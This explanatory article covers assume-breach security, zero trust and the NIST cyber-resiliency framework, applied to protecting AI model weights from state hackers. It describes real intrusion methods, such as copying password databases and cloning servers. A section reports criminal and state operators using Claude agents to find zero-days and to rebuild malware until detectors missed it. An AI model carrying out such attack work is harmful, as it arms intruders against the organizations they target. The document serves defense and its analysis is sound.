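# Assume-breach security and cyber resiliency against state intruders

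## What assuming a breach means

Assume breach is a rule that defenders should design and run computer systems as if an intruder were already inside. This is a planning assumption and doesn't mean that anyone has broken in. Designers still try to keep attackers out, but they also have to work out how far an attacker on the inside could get and how long it would take someone to notice.

The rule grew out of experience with state intruders, hacking teams that a government runs or backs and that seek long-term access to their targets. The technical literature calls such a team an advanced persistent threat, or APT. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses the term for criminal groups with the same skill and patience (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021). According to the guideline, such teams succeed because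 modern systems are so large and complex that a skilled attacker will always find some weakness in the software, the staff or a supplier, and because defenders cannot count on finding and removing that attacker quickly.

### One stolen laptop, two networks

Older networks rely on a perimeter, a boundary of firewalls and login gateways meant to keep outsiders on the internet away from the organization's machines. Anyone who gets past it has wide access to what lies behind. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, another NIST guideline, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare this arrangement to an airport, where passengers clear one security checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. A checkpoint cannot enforce anything past its own location, so they advise placing it as close as possible to what it guards.

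Suppose a thief steals an accountant's laptop from a company that develops AI models and manages to log in as her. In a perimeter network, the thief needs only the laptop's saved connection to the office to get inside, and the company's other machines then trust the laptop. The thief can look for file servers, collect passwords that administrators left on shared machines, and use them to log in to one machine after another, which security staff call lateral movement. The blast radius, meaning everything an intruder can reach or damage from one compromised point, may include most of the company, including its research servers.

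In a network designed to assume breach, the same laptop doesn't gain access just by being connected. A checkpoint evaluates every request based on the user, the device, and whether the time and place look normal. The accountant's account can open only the accounting systems. Segmentation, the division of a network into parts with controlled connections between them, prevents her laptop from reaching the research servers. When she reports the theft, an administrator cancels the laptop's credentials. The thief still has whatever was on the disk and any records the account could open before then, so the company has suffered a real but limited loss.

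That result depends heavily on whose laptop was stolen. The checkpoints rely on the identity system, which consists of the accounts, credentials, signing keys and servers that determine who may access what. If the laptop had belonged to an engineer who runs that system, or to a researcher with the right to read the company's most valuable files, the checkpoints might well have approved every request. Ross and colleagues make the same point about state intruders, who may be impossible to tell from a disloyal employee once they act through a legitimate user's account.

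Few organizations remove their perimeter defenses when they start assuming a breach. Rose and colleagues expect most to use both approaches, since firewalls still block many attacks from the internet.

### Where the doctrine came from

Microsoft dates its Assume Breach strategy to 2009, but it had told few customers about it before *Red Teaming* (2014), a blog post that accompanied a white paper on the practice. Microsoft says its full-time Red Team attacks the company's live cloud services with the methods of real adversaries, while a Blue Team defends them. In 2016 the company added a Green Team to fix whole classes of weakness, such as passwords that developers leave in source code, which intruders use to move between systems.

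US defense officials were saying similar things in public by the end of 2010. That December Debora Plunkett, who headed the National Security Agency's work on protecting government networks, told a conference that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. Mike McConnell, a former head of the agency, told the same audience that an outside inspection had found no major system free of intruders. McConnell by then worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells services to the government, and his claim is hard to check. The journalist Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, answered that Plunkett's statement "wasn't exactly a revelation", because sound security had always had several layers and allowed for breaches.

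Engineers at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, tried to make a discipline of assuming a breach. Bodeau and Graubart (2011), in *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework*, built on work that their colleague Harriet Goldman had published the year before. They borrowed from resilience engineering, which studies how systems survive storms, breakdowns and accidents, but saw that its model fails against state intruders because it assumes an adverse event with a beginning and an end. A state intruder's campaign may run for years without any single event that a defender could point to, so a plan that takes effect when a disruption occurs may never be used.

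*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) states bluntly, "The adversary is in our networks." The report came from an 18-month study, with more than 50 briefings, by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force cited a 2008 compromise of classified military networks that began with one infected flash drive. It also cited the Pentagon's own red teams, small groups of testers who used tools that anyone could download. They disrupted military exercises so badly that the organizers typically had to reset the exercises and continue without the intrusion.

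The board sorted attackers into six tiers. Those at the bottom use flaws that are already public, and those in the middle can discover new ones. Tiers V and VI, which the board limited to a few countries such as the United States, China and Russia, can use billions of dollars and several years to create flaws in otherwise well-protected systems, for instance by tampering with components before delivery. The board judged a full defense against these tiers impossible and the protection of every military system to the highest standard unaffordable. It proposed isolating a small part of the force, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and giving it no other missions. The task force admitted that it had found no metric for how resilient a given system was. Its plan therefore rested on expert judgment and on the red teams' record, which is good evidence that the existing defenses failed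 but much weaker evidence that isolation would work.

Zero trust developed separately. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, argued publicly against trusting a machine because of its place on the network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name, and Rose and colleagues gave the idea a standard form in 2020. In their model, defenders assume that an attacker is present and trust the company's own network no more than any other. When a person or program requests a resource, an enforcement point in front of it holds the request and forwards it to a policy engine. The engine evaluates the requester's identity, the condition of the device, the organization's rules and outside information such as reports of current attacks. If it approves, a policy administrator opens a connection for that session only, with the fewest rights the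 task needs. Approval for one resource does not extend to others, and the engine can withdraw it during the session.

### Three ideas that people confuse

Assume breach, zero trust and cyber resiliency share a view of the attacker and are often used as synonyms, but they mean different things. Assume breach is the premise. Zero trust is one way to act on it, a method for deciding who gets access to what. Cyber resiliency is how well a system can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks. Ross and colleagues break it down into goals and techniques for engineers.

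A system can have zero trust without cyber resiliency, or cyber resiliency without zero trust. A hospital that restores every service within an hour of an attack is resilient, but it lacks zero trust if any intruder on its network can read every patient's file. A bank might check each request carefully and still stop work for a week if someone destroys the servers that do the checking. Ross and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. Zero trust aims to prevent unauthorized access to data and services, whereas cyber resiliency aims to keep an organization's essential work going with an adversary inside.

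That difference matters because attacks on the three classic properties of security do different kinds of harm. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who should not have it. Integrity fails when someone alters or destroys information without authority, and availability fails when the people who need a system cannot use it. Much of the thinking behind assume breach concerned integrity and availability. Plunkett's agency, according to Fox News, framed its task as maintaining availability and assuring integrity. The Defense Science Board defined resilience as the ability to provide "acceptable operations despite disruption". Ross and colleagues do list unauthorized disclosure among the harms that concern them, but they contrast their focus on the mission with a focus on protecting information. In some situations, they write, the best a defender can hope for is to slow the intruder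 until the mission is complete. A secret that will stay valuable for years has to be protected for all of that time.

To steal a secret, an intruder has to find it, move toward it and get it out of the victim's network. The last step is called exfiltration. All three steps can happen during the dwell time, the time between the intruder's entry and discovery. Ross and colleagues note that dwell time can last months or years, and that in the worst case nobody ever discovers the intruder.

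Defenders can use the same interval. They can put the most valuable asset in an enclave, a small, strictly isolated part of the network, and set an egress cap, a hard limit on how much data can leave a protected area per unit of time. They can also go threat hunting, which means searching the network for intruders that no alarm has reported. Evicting an intruder means removing it along with every means by which it could return. To test these measures, a security team can run an assumed-breach exercise, in which the testers start with access inside the network.

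### The file at the center

The weights of an advanced AI model are among the hardest tests of the doctrine. They are a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts on thousands of specialized processors until the model performs well. The finished numbers hold the model's abilities, so anyone who has all of them can run it, even if the developer stores them in pieces on many machines.

The research organization RAND (2024) estimated that the largest models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow substantially. The estimate rests partly on outsiders' guesses about OpenAI's GPT-4. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

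A thief who copies that file avoids nearly all the expense of creating the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and may be able to infer it from the weights. A thief who runs a private copy also avoids the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

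The size of the weights file helps the defender, because its theft is easier to notice or block than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Most people who work with a model do not need to read all of its weights, so a company can give them narrow interfaces that resist copying. But customers expect to use the model over the internet at any hour, so a commercial developer cannot simply keep the weights offline.

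RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and set out five security levels. Each names the attacker that a developer's defenses should be able to stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who look for easy openings and spend only moderate effort on any one target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading state hacking organizations.
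- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND's wording is weaker at the top of its scale. A system at SL4 should *likely* stop most of the operations in its class, while one at SL5 could *plausibly* do so, which is similar to the Defense Science Board's doubts about its own highest tiers. Assume breach takes for granted that an intruder of that class will eventually get past the perimeter. The question is then whether the developer can still protect the one file that matters.

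## How state intruders behave once inside

Most public knowledge about state intruders comes from investigators who reconstructed break-ins after they were detected. Four cases published between 2024 and 2026 are detailed enough to guide the design of defenses. The sample is skewed, because investigators link all four to China and Western agencies and security companies wrote the accounts, but it covers different groups, victims and aims.

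Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that broke into communications, energy, transport and water organizations in the United States. The main account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other partners. The group's targets and conduct did not fit ordinary espionage, so the US agencies concluded with high confidence that it wanted to be in position to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war.

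Salt Typhoon, by contrast, spies on phone and internet companies. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 12 other countries co-signed, covers activity that overlaps with the group's and dates it to at least 2021. The FBI counts victims in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the US government had been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in its telecom networks had become "perilous".

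BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return at will. *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025), by Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Google and its incident response firm, Mandiant, described the backdoor's use against US law firms, software providers and technology companies. Those targets make it the closest of the four to an attack on an AI developer.

The longest case became public in June 2026, when Mitchell (2026) reported in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* that the security company Sygnia had traced Velvet Ant, a Chinese-linked group, through a major organization's network. Sygnia calls the case Operation Highland.

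| Case | Way in | Time undetected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | Flaws in internet-facing routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways | At least five years in some networks | US agencies' incident response work at the victims |
| Salt Typhoon | Stolen logins and known router flaws | Over three years in one network | Public reports in late 2024, which the US government later confirmed |
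| BRICKSTORM | Mostly unknown; in at least one case a flaw with no fix yet | 393 days on average | Mandiant investigations from March 2025; some victims scanned their backups |
| Operation Highland | Internet-facing systems, then machine by machine | Nearly ten years | Sygnia's incident response work |

Investigators disagree about how Salt Typhoon got in. Talos, the research group of the router maker Cisco, found that the intruders had used legitimate logins in every incident it investigated except one, where they had probably exploited a Cisco flaw from 2018. It found no evidence for reports that they had also used three newer Cisco flaws. The NSA and its partners list two of those three among the flaws the intruders exploited. Cisco has an interest in the answer, but the two groups may have investigated different victims. Both found old weaknesses with available fixes. The agencies still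 call the first point of entry a "critical information gap".

### From foothold to theft

An intruder first needs a foothold, a machine it can return to. In these cases the foothold was usually a device at the edge of the network, such as a firewall, a router or a gateway that staff use to connect from outside. Many such devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Yoder and colleagues add that security teams often don't watch these devices or even have a full list of them. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one infected appliance and kept two or more others in reserve.

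Once inside, the intruder uses the victim's own administration tools, a technique known as living off the land. Volt Typhoon rarely ran malware after entry. Its operators typed commands into tools that come with Windows, so a scanner that looks for malicious files had little to find. They also studied the staff, and in one network they extracted the record of successful logins. CISA and its partners suspect that in some cases they avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. A zero-trust checkpoint that flags requests at odd times would not have flagged logins made during working hours.

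The next stage is credential theft. In most large Windows networks, servers called domain controllers hold a database with the scrambled password of every account. Windows locks the database file while the server runs. Volt Typhoon got around the lock by using a built-in command to take a snapshot of the disk and copying the database from it. The group most likely cracked the passwords on its own machines, where failed guesses trigger no alarm. It came back for fresh copies, probably taking the database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years.

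Many companies run their servers as virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software and can be duplicated from a central console. In at least two cases, the BRICKSTORM intruders used this console to clone critical servers, such as domain controllers. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never ran, and they could read the files straight off the copied disk. In a log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruders deleted the clone 28 minutes after they started making it.

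Other groups collected passwords as people typed or sent them. Salt Typhoon's operators recorded administrators' login traffic as it passed through routers they controlled. Velvet Ant replaced parts of the login software on Linux servers with altered versions, and investigators found a file of captured keystrokes that went back more than five years. Changing a password does little good against this method, because the altered software captures the new one too. Storm-0558, another Chinese group, forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key.

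When intruders have an administrator's password, their movement between machines looks like ordinary administration. At one water utility, Volt Typhoon spent nine months moving through a file server, a domain controller and two management servers. The last server was next to the control equipment and held saved connections that potentially led to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Salt Typhoon got past rules that admit only certain network addresses by giving a switch it controlled a new internal address and connecting from that address. It also used one phone company's equipment to attack another's.

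Operation Highland is the hardest case for anyone who plans to isolate a valuable file. The affected part of the network had no direct internet connection, and *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) described it as air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from other networks. But Sygnia's investigators found that the intruders had reached it through a chain of machines that began on the internet, so it was not truly air-gapped.

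State intruders then often wait. After obtaining passwords, Volt Typhoon did almost nothing except learn more about the network and renew its access. In another case, intruders installed a copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun to investigate, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The NSA and its partners warn that intruders often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to check whether they have been detected.

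Volt Typhoon also kept operating after it was publicly exposed. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hacked routers that hid the group's traffic. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reported that the group then relied more heavily on another system, which researchers at the telecom company Lumen call Silent Train. The group has assembled and dismantled this system's short chains of hacked routers and other devices since late 2023. It could build a new chain in under two minutes, so a list of the system's addresses goes out of date almost at once. Lumen's researchers notified hundreds of victims. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities.

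Collection and exfiltration come last, and in these cases the intruders mostly took small amounts of data. At the water utility, Volt Typhoon zipped diagrams and documents about control equipment. The BRICKSTORM intruders read the mail of developers and system administrators. In multiple cases they also used legitimate credentials to log in to the company's internal code repositories and download whole projects. Salt Typhoon's operators used separate channels for stolen data and hid it in the traffic of very busy machines.

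Model weights are much bigger than that, but thieves have moved data on a similar scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attackers the company caught using its Claude models, describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider, about half the size of a two-terabyte model.

### What dwell-time figures leave out

Mandiant's annual report is a standard source on dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and gives a global median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities.

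The lower figure mostly reflects criminal intrusions. A gang that encrypts a company's files for ransom ends its dwell time by announcing itself, whereas a spy has reason to stay hidden. If 80 of 100 investigations concern criminals found within two weeks and 20 concern spies found after four months, the median, which is the middle of the ranked list, falls among the criminals. It would be the same if the spies had stayed for four years.

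A higher median dwell time can be good news, because a long intrusion enters the data only once someone finds it. Mandiant attributes the 2025 rise largely to long espionage and North Korean cases. The 393 days for BRICKSTORM is a mean, which a few very long stays can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the 122-day median.

All of these figures leave out intruders who are still undetected, because investigators can calculate a dwell time only after discovery. The figures are also more likely to miss long stays than short ones, because long stays are more likely to be still under way. Jen Easterly, who headed CISA when it published its advisory, called the Volt Typhoon intrusions found by then "likely the tip of the iceberg", according to NE Herald's *US report shows malicious activity by Chinese state-sponsored cyber actor*. Lumen's lead researcher told Kapko that his team's observations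 were not a "complete census" of the group's activity. Google expects companies to keep finding traces of BRICKSTORM until at least the autumn of 2027, Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported.

The start dates of these intrusions are uncertain too. Many BRICKSTORM intruders stayed longer than the victims' logs went back, since companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. In those cases, investigators can date only the oldest surviving trace.

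Nobody knows how many intruders are missing from the data, but a designer who expects a state intruder should still plan for a stay of a year or more rather than the 14-day median. Over 393 days, an intruder could steal a two-terabyte model by removing about five gigabytes a day.

### Intruders with AI agents

AI had little effect on the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Kutscher wrote that the vast majority still came from basic human and systemic failures. Anthropic's reports show state operators adopting AI faster than Mandiant's cases suggest. In November 2025 the company described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic wrote, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this method, with people choosing the targets and reviewing what the agents stole.

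One operation in the September report matches public accounts of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds compromise. Its agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. When one did, they rewrote and rebuilt the program until nothing detected it, then prepared it for use again. Attackers used to have to build a new tool by hand each time defenders learned to recognize the old one. Replacing a tool now takes them almost no work, at least for this kind of detection. But rebuilding a program doesn't hide what an intruder does with it. Cloning a domain controller, for example, still leaves an entry in the console's log.

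The second operation is relevant to how intruders gain a foothold, because its agents worked on the same kinds of device through which Volt Typhoon enters. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators who were probably in Changsha. The agents took apart the software of network appliances, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code on a copy in the operators' lab, repeating the cycle until something worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists, in one month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that its collection matched state intelligence priorities, but this does not prove that a government ran it.

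Vendors can fix a flaw once they know of it, which helps defenders who install updates quickly. But Kutscher estimated that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the fixes came out.

Anthropic's evidence has the same gap as the dwell-time figures, because the company can describe only the users it caught. Some operators now work where no AI developer can see them. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China now run AI on the computers of companies they have broken into, which costs them nothing and reduces outside monitoring. *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers suspect the hacker in that campaign built custom tools with language models.

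The Defense Science Board's tiers, which rank attackers who can discover new flaws above ordinary hackers, are also becoming less meaningful. Two of the operators in the Changsha case were undergraduates. They and the Russian group used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards, but those safeguards would not constrain a state that had stolen the weights.

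## Turning the NIST resiliency framework into a design

A state intruder with stolen passwords may go unnoticed for a year or more, so a designer cannot rely on detecting the intrusion. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (NIST SP 800-160 Volume 2) describes how to design systems with that limit in mind.

The method began at MITRE with Bodeau and Graubart's 2011 framework. *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Aid* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2015) updated the framework and added guidance on applying its techniques. NIST published its own version in November 2019 and replaced it with Revision 1 in December 2021. As FedScoop reported, the revision matched the recommended controls to SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, and to a MITRE catalogue of attacker behavior. Revision 1 was still the current version in March 2026.

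Ross and colleagues warn readers not to treat the guideline as a recipe. Organizations choose the parts that suit them, and nobody can apply all of the techniques at once.

### Goals and objectives

The four goals come from the definition of cyber resiliency. Anticipating means staying prepared for trouble, and withstanding means keeping essential work going during it. Recovering means restoring that work during and after an attack. Adapting means changing the work, or the systems behind it, as threats and technology change. These goals are too general to build from, so the analysis starts from eight objectives, most of which support more than one goal.

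| Objective | What the system should achieve | Goals it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent or avoid | Stop an attack from succeeding | Anticipate, withstand |
| Prepare | Keep realistic plans for expected trouble | All four |
| Continue | Keep essential work going for as long as possible | Withstand, recover |
| Constrain | Limit the damage | Withstand, recover |
| Reconstitute | Restore as much of the work as possible | Recover |
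| Understand | Know what depends on what, and what state it is in | All four |
| Transform | Change working processes to handle threats better | Recover, adapt |
| Re-architect | Change the system's structure to handle threats better | Recover, adapt |

Ross and colleagues expect each organization to restate the objectives in its own terms and rank them. "Stop an attack from succeeding" could mean keeping intruders out or, for a company that assumes they are already in, stopping them from stealing files.

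### What the fourteen techniques do to an intruder

The objectives describe what a system should achieve, and the fourteen techniques are ways to achieve it. The guideline lists the techniques alphabetically, and the table below groups them by their main effect on an intruder, though most have several. The last column shows whether defenders must notice something before the technique helps.

| Main effect | Technique | What defenders do | Needs detection first? |
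|---|---|---|---|
| Confines the intruder | Segmentation | Separate parts of the system by importance and trustworthiness | Only to redraw boundaries during an attack |
| | Privilege Restriction | Give users and programs only the rights they need | Only to change rights during an attack |
| | Realignment | Remove functions and connections that essential work doesn't need | No |
| | Coordinated Protection | Layer defenses and make sure they don't interfere with one another | No |
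| Misleads or wears out the intruder | Deception | Hide real assets and plant false ones | No |
| | Unpredictability | Make changes at random times or in random ways | No |
| | Diversity | Use different products, so that one flaw doesn't open everything | No |
| | Dynamic Positioning | Spread data and functions over several machines, or move them | Only for some moves |
| | Non-Persistence | Keep data, services and connections only as long as needed | No |
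| Exposes the intruder | Analytic Monitoring | Collect and analyze signs of trouble across the system | It is part of detection |
| | Contextual Awareness | Keep a current picture of resources, threats and dependencies | It is part of detection |
| | Substantiated Integrity | Check whether anyone has altered critical software, data or hardware | No |
| Outlasts the intruder's damage | Adaptive Response | Change settings, access or resources as events unfold | Yes |
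| | Redundancy | Keep several protected copies of critical resources | No |

Eight of the fourteen techniques need no prior detection. This matters against the BRICKSTORM intruders, who stayed for 393 days on average. A boundary already in place would have obstructed them from the first day, while Adaptive Response would have done nothing until someone noticed them.

Ross and colleagues divide the techniques into 50 narrower approaches, some of them classified unexpectedly. For example, encryption comes under Deception because it hides the content of information from an adversary.

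### Assuming compromised resources

Five strategic design principles guide the choice among techniques. Designers should focus on critical assets that many functions share, build systems that are easy to change, reduce the number of points an attacker can reach, assume that some resources are compromised, and expect adversaries to evolve. Fourteen structural principles, such as limiting the need for trust, turn these into advice about architecture.

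The principle of assuming compromised resources is the guideline's version of assume breach, but it goes further than expecting an intruder on the network. Any component, from a chip to a running service, may be compromised without the owner ever finding out. Designers should therefore minimize the harm that could result from the compromise of any one product or type of technology. They should also plan for discovering that a component they depend on was compromised.

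Ross and colleagues mark this principle as incompatible with hierarchical protection, an older rule of security engineering that a component does not need protection from components more trustworthy than itself. A file server following that rule would accept whatever the login server sends. With the newer principle, the login server may be compromised, so the file server needs some check of its own. Volt Typhoon's repeated theft of password databases from domain controllers is a good reason to prefer the newer principle.

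The guideline also lists which objectives each principle supports. The principle "assume compromised resources" supports seven of the eight, all but "prevent or avoid." That makes sense if prevention means keeping the attacker out, since the principle assumes this has failed. But a company protecting a secret still needs to prevent its theft after a break-in, so it has to restate the objective before it can use the principle.

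### The analysis in five steps

Ross and colleagues set out the analysis as a sequence that an organization can shorten or repeat:

1. **Understand the context.** Establish who is responsible for the system and what costs they will accept, how it is built and used, and which attackers matter. Then restate and rank the objectives.
2. **Establish a baseline.** List the existing defenses and their gaps, choose criteria for judging improvements, and make a first assessment.
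3. **Analyze the system.** Find the resources that the work depends on, then take the attacker's side and write out attack scenarios stage by stage.
4. **Define and analyze alternatives.** Propose changes to technology and procedures, including those of supporting systems, and judge each against the criteria.
5. **Develop recommendations.** Combine changes that work together, check whether any of them makes a new attack possible, and schedule the work in phases.

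### A worked example: one secret file

Suppose a company keeps a secret two-terabyte file on a storage cluster, a group of servers that act as one large disk. The cluster holds three full copies so that the file stays available if a server breaks, and a backup server holds a fourth. A computing cluster reads the file several times a day. Ten administrators can log in to the storage servers.

**Context.** The designer assumes that a state intruder already controls one administrator's account and can wait a year. Ross and colleagues advise asking which property makes an asset critical, such as correctness, availability or "non-observability." For this file it is non-observability, because outsiders must not see it. The designer also has to decide which kind of failure is acceptable. If a security check breaks, this cluster will lock everyone out and work will stop, which a hospital could not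 accept for its patient records.

The objectives then fall into order:

- Prevent or avoid comes first, and the designer restates it as letting nobody take out a complete copy, even from inside.
- Constrain is next and means a limit on how much of the file any one account or machine can read.
- Understand requires a record of where every copy is and who has read it.
- Prepare means that staff rehearse cutting the cluster off.
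- Transform and re-architect matter mostly for later upgrades.
- Continue and reconstitute come last. Restoring the company's copy would do nothing about the thief's.

**Baseline.** The cluster has a firewall, individual passwords and a monitoring system that watches for failing disks. The company keeps its logs for 90 days, much shorter than the intruder's expected stay. The same ten administrators can access the backup server, which sits on the ordinary office network. On a scale from very low to very high, the designer rates the baseline very low on the two top objectives.

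**Analysis.** The critical resources include the file and everything that can open it, such as the accounts, the encryption keys and the console that manages virtual machines. Next the designer describes an attack. The intruder uses the administrator's account to open the console, clones the backup server, reads the file from the cloned disk and sends out about five gigabytes a day. The cloning step is modeled on the BRICKSTORM intruders, who cloned domain controllers. The attack never touches the storage cluster, where the company has put most of its protection. Ross and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker may choose backup servers as the best place to plant malware.

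**Alternatives.** The guideline has a lookup table that links techniques to objectives. Seven techniques support both of the top objectives: Adaptive Response, Diversity, Dynamic Positioning, Non-Persistence, Privilege Restriction, Segmentation and Unpredictability. The designer makes these choices:

- Segmentation puts the cluster in its own part of the network, which only the computing cluster can reach.
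- Privilege Restriction means that two people must approve any copy of the whole file.
- Non-Persistence opens the connection for each job, closes it afterward and deletes working copies.

Techniques outside the seven also help. Realignment removes unrelated services from the storage servers and takes those servers off the shared console. Encryption protects the stored file if the keys are kept elsewhere. Substantiated Integrity checks the login software for tampering, which could have detected the programs Velvet Ant altered.

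A design must also include ordinary security controls. Ross and colleagues leave many controls off their resiliency list because those controls mainly keep intruders out. Examples are managing user identifiers and controlling physical access to buildings. Ross and colleagues assume that an organization already has these controls, so a designer who worked only from the resiliency list could omit basic protections such as a lock on the server room.

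### Where the techniques conflict

The same lookup table also links Redundancy to the prevent or avoid objective. A spare copy keeps the work going when one server breaks, but redundancy is bad advice for protecting a secret, because every copy is another chance to steal the file.

Keeping extra copies of a file makes it harder to destroy but easier to steal. Suppose that an intruder has a 5% chance per year of breaking into each of the four copies, independently of the others. An attacker who wants to destroy the file must reach all four, and the chance of that is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. A thief needs only one, and the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single copy. In practice the copies share software and administrators, so their risks are correlated, which weakens both effects but doesn't eliminate them.

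Diversity has a similar problem. If two copies run on different operating systems, an attacker needs two flaws to destroy both but only one flaw, in either system, to steal the file. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that using Redundancy and Diversity together enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to get in or take data out. The designer therefore keeps one live copy on the cluster and one encrypted backup offline, with its key stored elsewhere. With only one live copy, a serious hardware failure may stop work for a day or more.

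Segmentation conflicts with Analytic Monitoring because a closed-off segment is harder to monitor. The designer puts a log collector inside the segment, but the collector needs a path out for its logs. An intruder could use that path to send out a stolen file, so the path needs a strict limit on data volume.

Dynamic Positioning, which looked promising in the lookup table, can make a system's state harder to track. Regularly moving the file between servers would outdate an intruder's map, but each move would also create a temporary copy and make the record of the file's location less clear. The designer rejects moving the whole file but might still split it into pieces on separate machines, which helps only if no single account can collect them all.

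**Recommendations.** In the first month, staff make the cheap changes: they delete the two surplus live copies, take the backup offline and introduce the two-person rule. The new segment and the log collector follow over several months. Before approving the plan, the designer checks whether it would make new attacks possible and finds that whoever controls the approval system could now approve a copy, so that system needs the same protection as the file. The plan should also name the events that would reopen the analysis, such as a request to use the file at a second site.

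### Matching defenses to known attacks

A designer who writes attack scenarios from memory will miss some, but can draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real intruders have used. The methods are grouped by purpose, such as stealing credentials or moving between machines. An appendix to the NIST guideline links them to the resiliency techniques and controls that might counter them. For instance, the designer can look up the theft of a domain controller's password database and find candidate defenses.

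The appendix uses a fixed vocabulary for what a defense might do: redirect the intruder, preclude an action, impede it, limit its damage or expose it. One of the guideline's examples is malicious browser extensions, which let an intruder keep a hidden presence on a victim's machine. All forms of Non-Persistence can weaken that presence, but closing the browser session when nobody needs it does the most.

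The vocabulary doesn't show how strong an effect is. In an example from Ross and colleagues, a network of decoys and a full suite of intrusion detection systems both count as detecting the intruder, although their effectiveness and scope differ widely. *Mapping Cyber Resiliency to the ATT&CK® Framework* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2021) documents a mapping of this kind for a design tool at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its entries are "potential effects" that controls could have if engineers tailor, implement and use them properly. The entries come from experienced analysts' judgment about what should work, not from measurements of attacks.

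MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency Metrics, Measures of Effectiveness, and Scoring* (2018) offers a method for scoring how well a system can meet its objectives and for comparing possible improvements. The scores depend on the program, how people use the system and, above all, the threat the analysts assume.

In a simplified version of the storage example, changing the weights reverses the decision. Suppose experts rate the original four-copy design 2 out of 5 for prevention and 5 for continuity, and the two-copy design 4 and 2. If prevention counts three times as much as continuity, the weighted averages are 2.75 for four copies and 3.5 for two, so the company should delete two copies. If a product manager insists on equal weights, the averages become 3.5 and 3, and the company should keep all four. The method is still useful because the two sides have to state what they disagree about, but the score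 doesn't measure how either design would fare against an intruder.

### Does the framework work?

No published study appears to compare organizations that use the framework with similar ones that don't, or to show fewer or smaller thefts after an organization adopted it. The case for the framework rests on the reasoning behind each technique, the mappings, and the long use of many of its parts in other fields. Backups, for instance, come from continuity planning, and checks for corrupted software come partly from safety engineering.

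The sources for that case are not independent of one another. Revision 1 has five authors, three of whom worked at MITRE, which also created the original framework, the attack catalogue and the scoring method. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and MITRE's engineers probably know the subject as well as anyone. But there is little sign that outsiders have checked whether the ratings predict what happens in an attack.

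A trial of the framework would be hard to design because organizations that use it don't all do the same thing. Ross and colleagues note that two architectures can be equally resilient and have radically different capabilities. A bad result could always mean that the organization chose the wrong techniques or applied them badly.

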